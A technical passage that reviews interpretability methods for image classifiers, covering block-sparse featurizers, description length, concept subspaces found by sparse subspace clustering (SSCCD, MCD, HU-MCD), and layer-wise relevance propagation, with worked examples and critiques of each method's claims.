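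These results suggest that SAE features are better units than neurons. But orientation is continuous, so there is no natural number of curve detectors to find. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a continuous region. A small group of features can span the whole subspace that contains the region, or many features can each cover a short stretch of it. They found that SAEs mix the two in a fragmented way, which they call dilution. The number of curve features may therefore depend on the SAE's settings as much as on the network.

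### One block for every orientation

*Structuring Sparsity*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and several universities, introduces block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which learn to rebuild activation vectors from a few active blocks. A block is a group of *b* directions that are active or inactive together, so it spans a subspace of up to *b* dimensions. An SAE is the special case *b* = 1, where each block is a single direction.

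The researchers trained a BSF with blocks of 16 directions on InceptionV1 and showed the network drawings of curves at 1,800 orientations. One block was active for all of them, and its output (the vector it adds to the reconstruction) traced a closed loop as the curve turned. The best-studied family of curve neurons has about ten members, so a block of 16 directions can include all their axes, and it is not surprising that one block can cover every orientation. The more informative result is that training grouped the orientations into one block without orientation labels.

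The researchers then divided the loop into harmonics, the components of a repeating signal. While the curve turns once, harmonic 1 goes round a circle once, harmonic 2 goes round twice and harmonic 3 three times. Harmonic 2 therefore takes the same value for a curve that bulges to the left and one that bulges to the right, which are 180 degrees apart. These are the shares of variance in the first four harmonics, in per cent:

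| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's output | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Block's output for harmonic 1 plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each harmonic occupies a plane, so the first three span six dimensions, even though orientation is a single number. Together they account for 89% of the variance. Any repeating signal is a sum of harmonics, so finding some variance in harmonics 2 and 3 proves little without a control, which the bottom row shows. The researchers kept only harmonic 1 of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The higher harmonics almost vanished, so neither the noise nor the block had created them.

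Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, go further and call the harmonics symmetries that the model has learned. The control does not support this stronger claim, because a ring of evenly spaced neurons with identical bump-shaped responses would also produce higher harmonics, unless each response were an exact cosine wave. Narrower bumps would produce more of them. Harmonics 2 and 3 may therefore be another way to describe the familiar curve-detecting neurons. Fel, Kowal and Byun also connect harmonic 2 with an earlier observation that some of these neurons respond alike to curves 180 degrees apart. The symmetry matches, but the experiment doesn't test whether those neurons depend on the harmonic 2 part of the block.

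### A sum of a few blocks

BSFs assume that each activation vector is a sum of parts from a few low-dimensional subspaces:

**a** = Σ_g **z**_g D_g + noise, with *g* running over the active blocks.

D_g is a matrix whose *b* rows are the directions of block *g*, and **z**_g lists the *b* coordinates along those directions. Their product is the block's output. Because the blocks' outputs are added together, separate blocks can describe a curved edge, a brown colour and a shadow in the same image patch. A method that assigns every activation vector to one subspace would need a separate subspace for that combination.

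Few of the possible properties are present in any one patch, so only a few blocks should be active. There is no similar reason for the coordinates inside an active block to be sparse. Suppose a plane holds a circle of orientations. A curve at 0 degrees has coordinates (1, 0), and one at 45 degrees has (0.71, 0.71). The SAE penalty from the aircraft study adds up absolute values, so it is 1 for the first curve and 1.41 for the second, even though neither is simpler than the other. Training can reduce the penalty by adding a separate direction at 45 degrees, and then others in between, so the SAE ends up tiling the circle with separate directions.

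BSFs measure a block's activity by its norm, ‖**z**_g‖, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The norm is 1 for both curves. Rotating the axes within the plane changes the points' coordinates but not their norms, so a penalty based on norms cannot favour one pair of axes over another. The BSF therefore learns the subspace, but the axes inside it are arbitrary.

*Structuring Sparsity* derives this kind of penalty from a probabilistic version of the model. Each block is inactive with probability 1 − π. When it is active, its coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius *R*. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². If the blocks' directions are known, the most probable coordinates are those that minimise

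½ ‖**a** − Σ_g **z**_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks),

where λ = σ² log[((1 − π)/π) × volume of the ball].

The penalty for an active block is λ, however its activity is divided among its coordinates. The volume of the ball is proportional to *R* to the power *b*, so for a large enough radius, a larger block has to improve the reconstruction by more to be worth activating. The derivation proves that block sparsity suits data of this kind, but the paper presents the claim that real activations are of this kind only as a hypothesis.

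The formula does not favour a loop over a filled disc. A BSF finds flat subspaces, and a curved region becomes visible only when someone plots a block's outputs. The researchers do this with principal component analysis, which finds new axes for the block and ranks them by how much the outputs vary along each. They colour each image patch by its position on the first three axes. In DINOv3, the general-purpose image encoder from the previous section, one block is active on arches, and its colours change smoothly from the foot of an arch to the top. Another is active on patches that range from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. The norm of the block's output shows where these patches are, and the output's position within the block shows which end of the range each patch resembles.

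### Three versions of the featurizer

Finding the optimal set of active blocks is intractable in general, so the researchers built three approximations. All three reconstruct the activation vector by summing the active blocks' outputs and learn their directions by reducing the squared reconstruction error. None applies ReLU to the coordinates, because setting negative values to zero would confine each block to a wedge of its subspace.

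The vanilla BSF computes all coordinates with a learned weight matrix and bias vector, as an SAE encoder does. It splits the coordinates into blocks, keeps the *k* blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The decoder has its own weights, and a limit on their size in each block is meant to stop the blocks' norms from drifting during training, which would distort the selection. With *b* = 1, the vanilla BSF is an SAE that keeps the *k* features with the largest absolute values.

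The Grassmannian BSF takes its name from the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. It requires the directions within a block to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another, and it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding:

**z**_g = γ **a** D_gᵀ,

where D_gᵀ is D_g with its rows and columns exchanged and γ is one learned number that all blocks share. The norm of a block is therefore γ times the length of the activation vector's projection onto its subspace. Like the vanilla version, this one keeps the *k* largest blocks. Training pulls the directions slowly out of alignment, so the researchers restore the right angles every 20 steps.

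The group lasso BSF has the same kind of encoder as the vanilla version but selects blocks by shrinking them. It multiplies each block's coordinates by

max(1 − θ_g/‖**z**_g‖, 0),

where θ_g is a learned threshold. A block with coordinates (3, 4) has norm 5. With a threshold of 1 it becomes (2.4, 3.2), with norm 4, and with a threshold of 6 it disappears. The training loss also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the norms. The number of active blocks varies from patch to patch, whereas the other two versions always use *k*.

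### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so the researchers first tested the BSFs on artificial data. They created 128 factors in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were two- or three-dimensional shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen factors, with no noise added. They used 300,000 points for training and another 100,000 for evaluation.

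For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted whether the factor was present. They measured R², the fraction of the variance in the factor's own vector that this block alone reconstructed. The three BSFs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. An oracle given the true subspaces and which of them were active reached 0.99. The SAE reached only about 0.53, although it could combine as many of its best-fitting features as the factor had dimensions.

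Two other featurizers with multidimensional units also did worse. SMixAE scored 0.71, and MFA, which assumes that each activation vector comes from a single region, scored 0.38. Allowing signed coordinates and selecting blocks by their norms raised SMixAE to 0.85. Adding several of MFA's subspaces together, instead of choosing among them, raised MFA to 0.88. These improvements suggest that the general principle matters more than the details of one architecture. Multidimensional units alone were not enough, since both methods had them before the changes.

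However, the data fit the BSFs' assumptions almost exactly. Each point is a sum of a few parts from small subspaces, and the factors occur independently. The researchers reported each method at its best settings. For the vanilla BSF, these were four active blocks, which matches the number of active factors, and four directions per block, which leaves room for any of the shapes. The test shows that BSFs recover this structure where it exists and that a standard SAE breaks it up. It is not evidence that a bird classifier's features are organised this way.

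### Description length

The comparison on real activations used the last layer of DINOv3, which produces a vector of 768 numbers for each image patch. Reconstruction accuracy can't settle it. A block with more directions has more freedom to fit the vector, so accuracy rises with *b* whether or not the layer contains multidimensional features. The researchers therefore used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector at a fixed accuracy. Their total has four parts:

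description length = bits for the list of active blocks + bits for their coordinates + bits for the residual + bits for the directions, shared among all the vectors.

A larger block reduces the third part because it leaves less unexplained. It increases the second because the message includes more coordinates, and usually the fourth because there are more directions to describe. Each coordinate takes a number of bits equal to half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its variance and the permitted error. A coordinate whose variance is 16 times the permitted error takes 2 bits. An extra dimension shortens the total only if it removes more bits from the residual than it adds elsewhere.

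To choose an accuracy (R²) for the main comparison, the researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers still worked on them. Classification of ImageNet photographs and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) barely got worse until R² fell to about 0.8, while estimating depth required about 0.9. The main comparison uses 0.8 and covers 288 trained featurizers, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions, dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and 8 to 64 active blocks per patch.

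For the Grassmannian BSF, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size fell as the dictionary grew. *Structuring Sparsity* emphasises that blocks shorten the list of active units. Specifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of directions needs about 247 bits to specify 24 active directions out of 12,288.

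Each reported curve instead holds the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed while *b* grows, so the SAE at *b* = 1 has as many units as the BSF but fewer directions. The list of active units is then equally long for both, and the blocks' advantage must come from a smaller residual. A comparison with equal numbers of directions would test the paper's argument about the list more directly.

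The evidence also varies with the featurizer. For the vanilla BSF, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did at least as well as blocks. The vanilla version matters because with *b* = 1 it is a common kind of SAE, while the Grassmannian version becomes an SAE whose encoder and decoder must share their directions. The group lasso BSF tolerated the largest blocks but left a residual that took more bits to encode. The researchers note that the minima are shallow and the tested sizes widely spaced, and they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

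Description length therefore moderately supports using small subspaces as units for DINOv3. It doesn't directly support using curved regions, because the calculation uses only variances. A loop and a filled disc with the same variance along each axis would take the same number of bits to describe.

### How many dimensions a block uses

A block may not use all of its directions. To estimate how many it uses, the researchers calculated its stable rank, which is the total variance of its coordinates divided by the variance along the direction where they vary most. For example, if a block of four directions has variances 4, 2, 1 and 1 along its principal axes, its stable rank is (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2. It would be 4 if all the variances were equal and 1 if only one direction varied. The paper's appendix applies the ratio to the covariance matrix of the coordinates, which, taken literally, squares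 the variances first and gives 1.4 in this example.

Fel and colleagues found that the average stable rank of 32,000 blocks in DINOv3 levelled off near 3, even when they allowed blocks of 16 directions. They conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions, and suggest that this reflects the three-dimensional scenes that images depict.

A block can have a low stable rank and still have variance in all its dimensions. For example, if one direction of a 16-dimensional block carries a third of the variance and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the stable rank is only 3. In the curve block, the figures for the drawn curves give a stable rank of about 3.4 if each harmonic spreads its variance evenly over its plane, but it takes six dimensions to reach 89% of the variance.

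*Structuring Sparsity* also reports the effective rank, which gives more weight to small variances. For the block with variances 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 3.4. At a block size of 16, the effective rank was about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs and about 3 for the group lasso BSF. The figure of two to four dimensions therefore measures how strongly a few directions dominate, not how many directions an analyst must keep to avoid losing much.

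Neither measure distinguishes a block that holds one multidimensional property from a block that holds several separate ones. A BSF with large blocks might put two unrelated directions into the same block because they often occur together, and the stable rank would rise just as it would for a circle. Engels and colleagues' criterion from the first section addresses this problem by testing whether some rotation splits the subspace into independent parts. *Structuring Sparsity* does not report such a test for its DINOv3 blocks.

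### Interpretable blocks and class decisions

The clearest match between a DINOv3 block and a known property concerns lighting. The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving artificial sun and searched for blocks whose outputs changed with the sun's position in the same way for every model. One block's norm tracked the amount of sunlight on the object, and another block tracked the cast shadows. This is good evidence that the blocks respond to illumination rather than to particular objects. But a norm is a single number, so a norm that tracks brightness doesn't by itself show that representing brightness requires a subspace.

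Such a block may be irrelevant to naming the object. A classifier might even do better by ignoring it, since the same bird can sit in sun or shade. *Structuring Sparsity* does not measure how much any block contributes to a class decision. DINOv3 was trained on unlabelled images and has no class scores of its own. InceptionV1 has class scores, but many non-linear layers separate the curve detectors from its logits, and the curve experiment does not extend past the block.

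The paper also compares blocks with ImageNet classes by finding the single block that best detects each class, using labelled images to choose a direction within the block. Blocks generally scored higher than single SAE directions, and the gap was wider for larger blocks. Part of this advantage may come from choosing the direction with labels, because a larger block offers more directions to choose from while an SAE feature offers only one. The chosen detector is still a single direction, although the block helped the researchers find it.

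In another test, linear classifiers trained on the BSF coordinates did better on ImageNet than classifiers trained on the original activation vectors. Both tests show that the blocks contain information about classes, but a newly trained classifier can use information that an existing one ignores. The researchers also measured how closely the weight vector of a classifier trained on the original activations fits inside one block's subspace. This measurement covers only one of the two vectors that determine a block's contribution to a logit. A block's subspace could contain a class's whole weight vector, and the block would still add nothing to the logit for an image in which it is inactive.

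Maps of where a unit is active don't establish what it represents either. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, that each ImageNet class tended to have two dominant SAE features. One was active on the object, such as a rabbit. The other was active everywhere except on the object, but only in images that contained it, so the background patches evidently carried information about an object elsewhere in the image. A heatmap of a block's norm can be misread in the same way, since the block may be active away from the object it represents.

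Only one experiment changes a block and observes the effect on a model's output. It uses Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. The researchers prompted it for a pretzel and set one block to various values that occur for pretzels, which produced pretzels with different twists and knots. Moving through the values of blocks for hats and cups of coffee also gradually changed the pictures. These examples suggest that the blocks influence image generation, but generating an image does not require the model to choose between classes.

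Calculating contributions would be simple for a classifier with a linear final layer. If **r** is the residual, **w** a class's weights and *b*₀ its bias, then

logit = Σ_g **w**·(**z**_g D_g) + **w**·**r** + *b*₀.

The BSF rebuilds the activation vector by adding the blocks' outputs, so the sum is exact even though thousands of blocks in 768 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. When blocks overlap, however, the encoder determines how much of the shared part each one receives, so two BSFs that reconstruct equally well could attribute the result to different blocks. For a choice between two similar species, **w** would be the difference between their weight vectors.

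The residual, the part of the activations that the blocks leave out, could be a serious problem for such a choice. Its size differs between featurizers. The rounding experiment suggests that ImageNet classification can tolerate an error of about 20% of the variance in the activation vectors. But the evidence that separates two similar birds may account for very little of the variance, and much of that evidence could lie in the residual.

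## Dividing a classifier's activations by clustering

An older line of work looks for subspaces in trained classifiers. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, defined a concept as a low-dimensional subspace of activation space and found such subspaces by clustering activation vectors. A year later they developed SSCCD into multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which also calculates each subspace's exact contribution to a logit. Both methods are post hoc, so they explain a classifier without retraining it. *Structuring Sparsity* describes MCD as, to the authors' knowledge, the first method to treat a concept as genuinely multidimensional.

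Earlier methods gave each concept a single direction. ICE, for example, can use principal component analysis (PCA) of the activation vectors to find these directions. Vielhaben and colleagues compared SSCCD with this approach on photographs of basketball, using VGG16, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. SSCCD found one subspace for players' shirts of many colours and others for heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls. PCA split the shirts among several directions and found none for the ball. PCA did better on golden retrievers, which look more alike. The comparison relied on looking at maps, but it shows why a concept that varies between images might need several dimensions.

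### From activation vectors to subspaces

The analyst first chooses a set of images, from one class or from many. The network produces an activation vector at each position of each image, and the method takes a random sample of these vectors. It then writes each vector **a**_i as a combination of the others,

**a**_i = Σ_j r_ij **a**_j, with r_ii = 0,

and looks for a solution in which few of the coefficients r_ij are large. This step comes from Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*. A vector in a *d*-dimensional subspace can generally be built from *d* other vectors in that subspace. A vector from elsewhere would usually bring in components that further vectors then have to cancel, so the shortest recipe tends to stay within one subspace. Finding the shortest recipe is intractable in general. Elhamifar and Vidal instead minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute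 values, and they prove that this picks vectors from the right subspace under certain conditions on the subspaces and the data.

Ordinary clustering methods such as k-means group points that are close together, whether or not they lie in the same subspace. The points (1, 0) and (10, 0) lie on the same line through the origin but are 9 units apart, while (0, 1) lies on a different line but is only about 1.4 units from (1, 0). Self-representation links (1, 0) and (10, 0) because each is a multiple of the other.

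Real activation vectors never fit a small subspace exactly, so SSCCD and MCD use a variant that tolerates noise. They also discard vectors with unusually large coefficients, using the 75th percentile as the cut-off. If that percentile is taken over the whole sample, the method ignores a quarter of the vectors when it finds the subspaces.

The coefficients define a graph in which the link between vectors *i* and *j* has strength |r_ij| + |r_ji|. Spectral clustering divides this graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. PCA then finds the main directions of variation in each group, and a rule published in 1971 for estimating dimension determines how many to keep. The remaining directions span the concept's subspace, which the analyst can apply to new images. Finally, MCD collects every direction perpendicular to all the subspaces into one more subspace, which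 holds the residual.

### Splitting a vector among overlapping subspaces

Neither the classifier's training nor the clustering makes the subspaces perpendicular, so projecting a vector onto each of them separately would count some of it twice. For example, if two one-dimensional subspaces lie along **c**₁ = (1, 0) and **c**₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then the activation vector (1, 1) has projection (1, 0) onto the first and (0.6 + 0.8)**c**₂ = (0.84, 1.12) onto the second. These projections add up to (1.84, 1.12), not the original (1, 1).

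MCD solves for all the parts at once. It needs coefficients *s* and *t* with

s(1, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1).

The second entry gives t = 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the first then gives s = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The parts are (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 1), which add up to (1, 1). For a class with weights (1, 0) and no bias, the logit is 1, and the parts contribute 0.25 and 0.75. The separate projections would have contributed 1 and 0.84.

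This solution is unique only if no subspace contains a nonzero vector that is a sum of vectors from the others. Vielhaben and colleagues state a weaker condition, that no two subspaces share a direction, which isn't enough. If we add a third subspace along (0, 1), no two of the three share a direction, but (1, 1) is now also the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the contributions are ambiguous. The problem is unlikely to arise in their main experiments, where the subspaces of a class have about 210 dimensions in total and the layer has 2,048.

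A drawback of joint decomposition is that the part assigned to one subspace depends on which others are in the analysis. Without **c**₂, the coefficient of **c**₁ for the vector (1, 1) would be 1 instead of 0.25, and the rest would be left in the residual. Nearly parallel subspaces can also receive large parts that cancel. If **c**₂ were (0.995, 0.1), the vector (0, 1) would have coefficients of about −10 and 10, although it is almost perpendicular to both. A large contribution may then reflect the angle between two subspaces more than the content of the image.

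MCD does not assume that subspaces are perpendicular, although Puścian (2026) says it does in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*. Puścian computes contributions from separate projections, which would not recover the logit if the subspaces overlapped.

### When the contributions add up

Write **a**_k for the part of **a** in subspace *k* and **r** for the residual. Together they add up to **a**, so multiplying by a class's weights **w** and adding its bias *b* gives

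logit = Σ_k **w**·**a**_k + **w**·**r** + b.

This is MCD's completeness relation. Like the sum over the blocks of a BSF, it does not require perpendicular subspaces, but every operation after the chosen layer must be linear. A ReLU would break it. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, but ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2. Averaging over positions is linear, so the relation is exact for the last hidden layer of many convolutional networks and of Swin, a transformer that averages its patches. For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a linear approximation, which would make the contributions approximate too.

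The relation holds however large the residual is, so MCD also has a completeness score, η, that measures how much of a class's weight vector the concepts cover. If **w**_⊥ is the part of **w** perpendicular to all the subspaces,

η = 1 − ‖**w**_⊥‖² / ‖**w**‖².

Suppose the only concept is the first axis and **w** = (3, 4). Then η = 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. For an image with activations (5, 0.5), the concept contributes 15 and the residual 2. For an image with activations (1, 3), the concept contributes 3 and the residual 12. Both images have the same η because it depends only on the weights, so one still has to check how much the residual contributes to each decision.

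### Where a concept occurs and where it matters

MCD draws two maps for each concept. The activation map shows the length of **a**_k at each position, enlarged to the size of the image. The relevance heatmap shows the concept's contribution at each position, **w**·**a**_k, which can be negative. A concept can be strongly present where it contributes nothing or lowers the class score. Across ten ImageNet classes, the positive part of the relevance heatmaps had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the activation maps.

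In one photograph of a police van, the two subspaces that contributed most were active on the windows and livery, and three others were active on blue lights, tyres and a building. All five raised the logit, even the one for the building, while the residual, which covered mainly background, lowered it. Vielhaben and colleagues named each subspace by looking at the three test images that activated it most. These names have the same weakness as the labels in the aircraft study.

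SSCCD's maps show the angle between each activation vector and the subspace. The angle ignores the vector's length, so a weak response can look the same as a strong one. To measure relevance, SSCCD marks the region where the angle is small and uses a separate attribution method to score everything in that region, including the parts of the activation vectors outside the subspace. MCD's contributions avoid this problem, but they are exact only in the last layer.

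### Angles between subspaces

Both methods compare subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. **c**₁ and **c**₂ above have one principal angle, about 53 degrees, whose cosine is 0.6. A floor and a wall, treated as planes through the origin, share a line and meet at a right angle, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

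The Grassmann distance combines the angles between two subspaces into one number. SSCCD takes the square root of the sum of the squared angles, which tends to grow with the number of dimensions. MCD takes the root mean square of the angles, so that subspaces of different sizes are comparable. In radians, MCD's distance runs from 0, when one subspace contains the other, to 1.57, when they are perpendicular.

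To test whether the distance tracks visual similarity, Vielhaben and colleagues used SSCCD to find four concepts in each of four classes of vehicle and four more in all the classes combined. They named the 20 subspaces by eye and sorted them by distance from a wheel subspace found in trailer trucks. Wheel subspaces from different classes were close together, and background subspaces formed another group. The wheel subspaces found in other classes also picked out wheels on trailer trucks. This agreement between separately computed subspaces is better evidence than a good-looking map, though wheels on four kinds of vehicle are an easy case.

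They came closer to a fine-grained comparison by using portraits from the CelebA dataset and a ResNet50 trained to recognise 40 attributes. Subspaces found in male faces for the chin, nose and hairline also responded to female faces, but slightly less. The smallest angle to the subspace, divided by the threshold angle for calling it active, averaged 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 for male faces and 0.99, 1.05 and 1.01 for female faces. The difference is consistent but small, and these subspaces probably capture mostly features common to both groups.

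### Comparisons with other ways of dividing the layer

The main MCD experiments used ResNet50v2, which is a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure, and ten ImageNet classes, among them airliner, zebra and container ship. For each class, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until η reached 0.5. They compared sparse subspace clustering with k-means, with PCA as in ICE, and with a version that rotates each subspace to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. The table gives averages over the ten classes.

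| Clustering method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 44.2 | 4.8 | 1.19 |
| The same, made perpendicular | 44.2 | 4.8 | 1.57 |
| k-means | 74.7 | 2.7 | 0.83 |
| PCA | 1 | 146.7 | 1.57 |

MCD needs five concepts where PCA needs 147, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that its explanations are more concise. But each MCD concept is a 44-dimensional subspace, so MCD uses 220 dimensions in total, more than PCA's 147. Its explanations are therefore more concise only if a person can understand a 44-dimensional subspace as one thing. The blocks in DINOv3 were far smaller, with two to four dominant dimensions, though they came from a different network and method.

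The distance of 1.19 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. Two random subspaces of this size would be more than 80 degrees apart, so concepts from the same class share some structure. Making the subspaces perpendicular assigns the shared part to whichever one comes first. In the resulting maps, only one concept was broadly active, and the dog's head and fur were no longer separate.

A second comparison assigned each position in an image to its most active concept, then used an algorithm to paint over the regions of one concept after another, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy fell faster with sparse subspace clustering than with k-means or with ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and clusters them. With PCA and the perpendicular version, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. A steep fall is not always a good sign, since a method could produce one by assigning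 the whole object to one concept. Like the patch blurring in the aircraft study, this test is also limited because it changes pixels rather than subspaces.

MCD's results also depended on how the network had been trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts gave η = 0.89 in an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.84 in Swin, but only 0.49 in ResNet50v2. Averaged over the ten classes, 30 concepts in ResNet50v2 still covered less of the weight vector than three did in ResNet50. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret this as a sign that ResNet50v2 has a richer activation space. When describing the maps, they call ResNet50's concepts narrower than ResNet50v2's in one passage and broader in the next.

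### What the analyst decides and what the clusters miss

The analyst's choices can change the explanation. In a test on police vans, Vielhaben and colleagues set the number of SSCCD concepts to five and found one for emergency lights in ResNet50 but none in VGG16. They took this as a hint that the two networks used different strategies. Their appendix weakens this inference, because the emergency lights also appear in VGG16 once the number of concepts exceeds five. The automatic rule for choosing the number, which looks for a gap in a set of values computed from the graph, gave only two concepts. In MCD, the target for η often determines the number, but the analyst still chooses that target and the rule for estimating each subspace's dimension.

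Completeness is exact in ResNet50's final block, but concepts are also broadest there, which is a drawback for classes that differ in a small part. For police vans, the first SSCCD concept in that block covered the whole upper part of the vehicle and some buildings behind it. One block earlier, SSCCD found separate concepts for the body, lights and tyres.

The clustering also ignores the class weights, so it finds patterns that are common in the sample whether or not they affect the decision. In ResNet50, the sky behind police vans formed a concept with an average relevance of 0.02, compared with 5.4 for the livery and windows. Including such a concept does little harm, because its low relevance score makes it easy to spot. The more serious problem is that relevant evidence may not form a cluster or survive the PCA step if it is rare or varies little between images. It then ends up in the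 residual. Choosing subspaces by relevance from the start, as in the butterfly study in the next section, addresses this problem.

A large residual weakens any explanation, and at η = 0.5 half the squared length of the weight vector lies outside the concepts. For fine-grained classes, even a high η can mislead. Suppose class A has weights (4, 1), class B has weights (4, −1), and the only concept is the first axis. Then η is 0.94 for each class, but the difference between their weights is (0, 2), so the choice between A and B depends entirely on the residual. An analyst comparing two similar species should compute η for the difference between their weights. Vielhaben and colleagues report η only for single classes, and most of their ten classes look very different from one another.

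*Structuring Sparsity* also objects that MCD assigns each activation vector to one subspace, when the vector may be a sum of parts from several. This objection applies only to the clustering step, because the later decomposition gives each vector a part in every subspace. Clustering may therefore merge properties that often occur together into one concept, which could be one reason MCD's subspaces are so large.

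### Human-understandable MCD and other successors

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the subspace clustering, the PCA step and the completeness relation, but replaces the grid positions with image segments. Its method, HU-MCD, cuts each image into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on outlines drawn by people. It then passes each segment through the classifier with a mask that suppresses the rest of the image, and clusters the resulting vectors. The average number of segments per image determines the number of clusters.

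In an online study, 41 participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in a word or two. The results are percentages.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Recognised, with a description no other concept shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.24 | 67.12 | 61.03 |
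| ACE | 42.93 | 45.66 | 37.83 |
| MCD | 31.22 | 50.34 | 38.43 |

Guessing would give 20%. Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but had trouble telling them apart. Requiring at least five MCD concepts per class may have made this worse, because splitting broad subspaces can produce near-duplicates. HU-MCD's advantage may also come largely from SAM, whose segments are easy for people to name but are not derived from the classifier.

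Completeness improved less than understandability. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* lists between 11 and 20 clusters per class, with completeness (η) between 0.65 and 0.79, so 21% to 35% of the squared length of the weight vector remains unexplained.

Segments may be a poor fit for fine-grained classes, where the evidence is often a colour or texture within a part. *ConceptScope* (2025), which introduces a method using sparse autoencoders, criticises HU-MCD for finding concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and reports that its own autoencoders separate commercial, military and jet aircraft. This criticism comes from a competitor and rests on examples, but Grobrügge and colleagues also name more fine-grained classes as a task for future work.

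Puścian applied the clustering to SigLIP, an encoder for images and text that has no class scores, and trained a new linear classifier to supply them. The subspaces' contributions to these scores therefore explain the new classifier, and different labels could give the same subspaces quite different roles. In one picture labelled as containing a vehicle, the largest contribution came from a subspace that was active on the rider's body and not on the bike. Puścian also reports that SigLIP represents whole scenes better than small parts.

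## Butterfly classes explained by relevant subspaces

Clustering finds common patterns in a layer, and the analyst learns only afterwards which of them affect a class score. In 2022 researchers introduced two methods that use the score during the search. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the one subspace that carries the most evidence for a class. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the activation space into several subspaces, each with its own part of the evidence. The researchers used DRSA to explain how a classifier recognises six kinds of butterfly.

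Both methods work in layers well before the class scores, where small patterns such as the markings on a wing are more likely to be represented separately. Non-linear steps follow these layers, so calculating contributions there requires an attribution method, which divides a network's output among its inputs or the neurons of a layer.

### Relevance in non-linear networks

For a linear model, the natural share of the output to assign each input is its value times its weight. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, list three properties of these shares that an attribution method should keep. The shares add up to the output, a property the paper calls conservation. Each share depends on both the input and how the model uses it. The sign of a share shows whether the input is evidence for or against the class.

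Trying to keep these properties by replacing the network with a linear approximation near a reference image works badly for strongly non-linear functions. For example, near zero the inputs to the product *x* times *y* matter only jointly, and a linear approximation there gives no credit to either. Deep networks also have few meaningful reference images, and their gradients can change erratically between inputs that look alike, so the resulting heatmaps are noisy.

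Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids approximating the whole network at once. It starts with the logit of a class and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Suppose neuron *k* has already received relevance R_k. The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides that amount among the neurons *j* of the layer below in proportion to what each of them added to neuron *k*:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik) R_k.

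Here a_j is the activation of neuron *j* and w_jk is its weight into neuron *k*. The sum in the denominator includes neuron *k*'s bias, whose share of the relevance is not passed back to earlier layers, so the relevance that reaches the pixels adds up to the logit only approximately.

For example, a neuron with relevance 3 might have two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 1 and −1. The inputs contribute 2 and −1, for a total of 1, so LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 6 and −3. These correctly sum to 3, but they are large because the contributions partly cancel. The LRP-γ rule reduces this effect by multiplying every positive weight by 1 + γ before it calculates the shares. With γ = 0.5, the inputs contribute 3 and −1, and their relevances become 4.5 and −1.5. As γ grows, the relevances approach 3 and 0. A large γ therefore gives cleaner heatmaps but plays down evidence against the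 class.

Samek and colleagues recommend different rules for different layers and warn that a careless choice can produce poor explanations. The VGG16 experiments with PRCA and DRSA, for instance, used a γ of 0.5 in the first two blocks of layers and smaller values in later blocks, down to zero in the last.

### An extra layer that leaves the output unchanged

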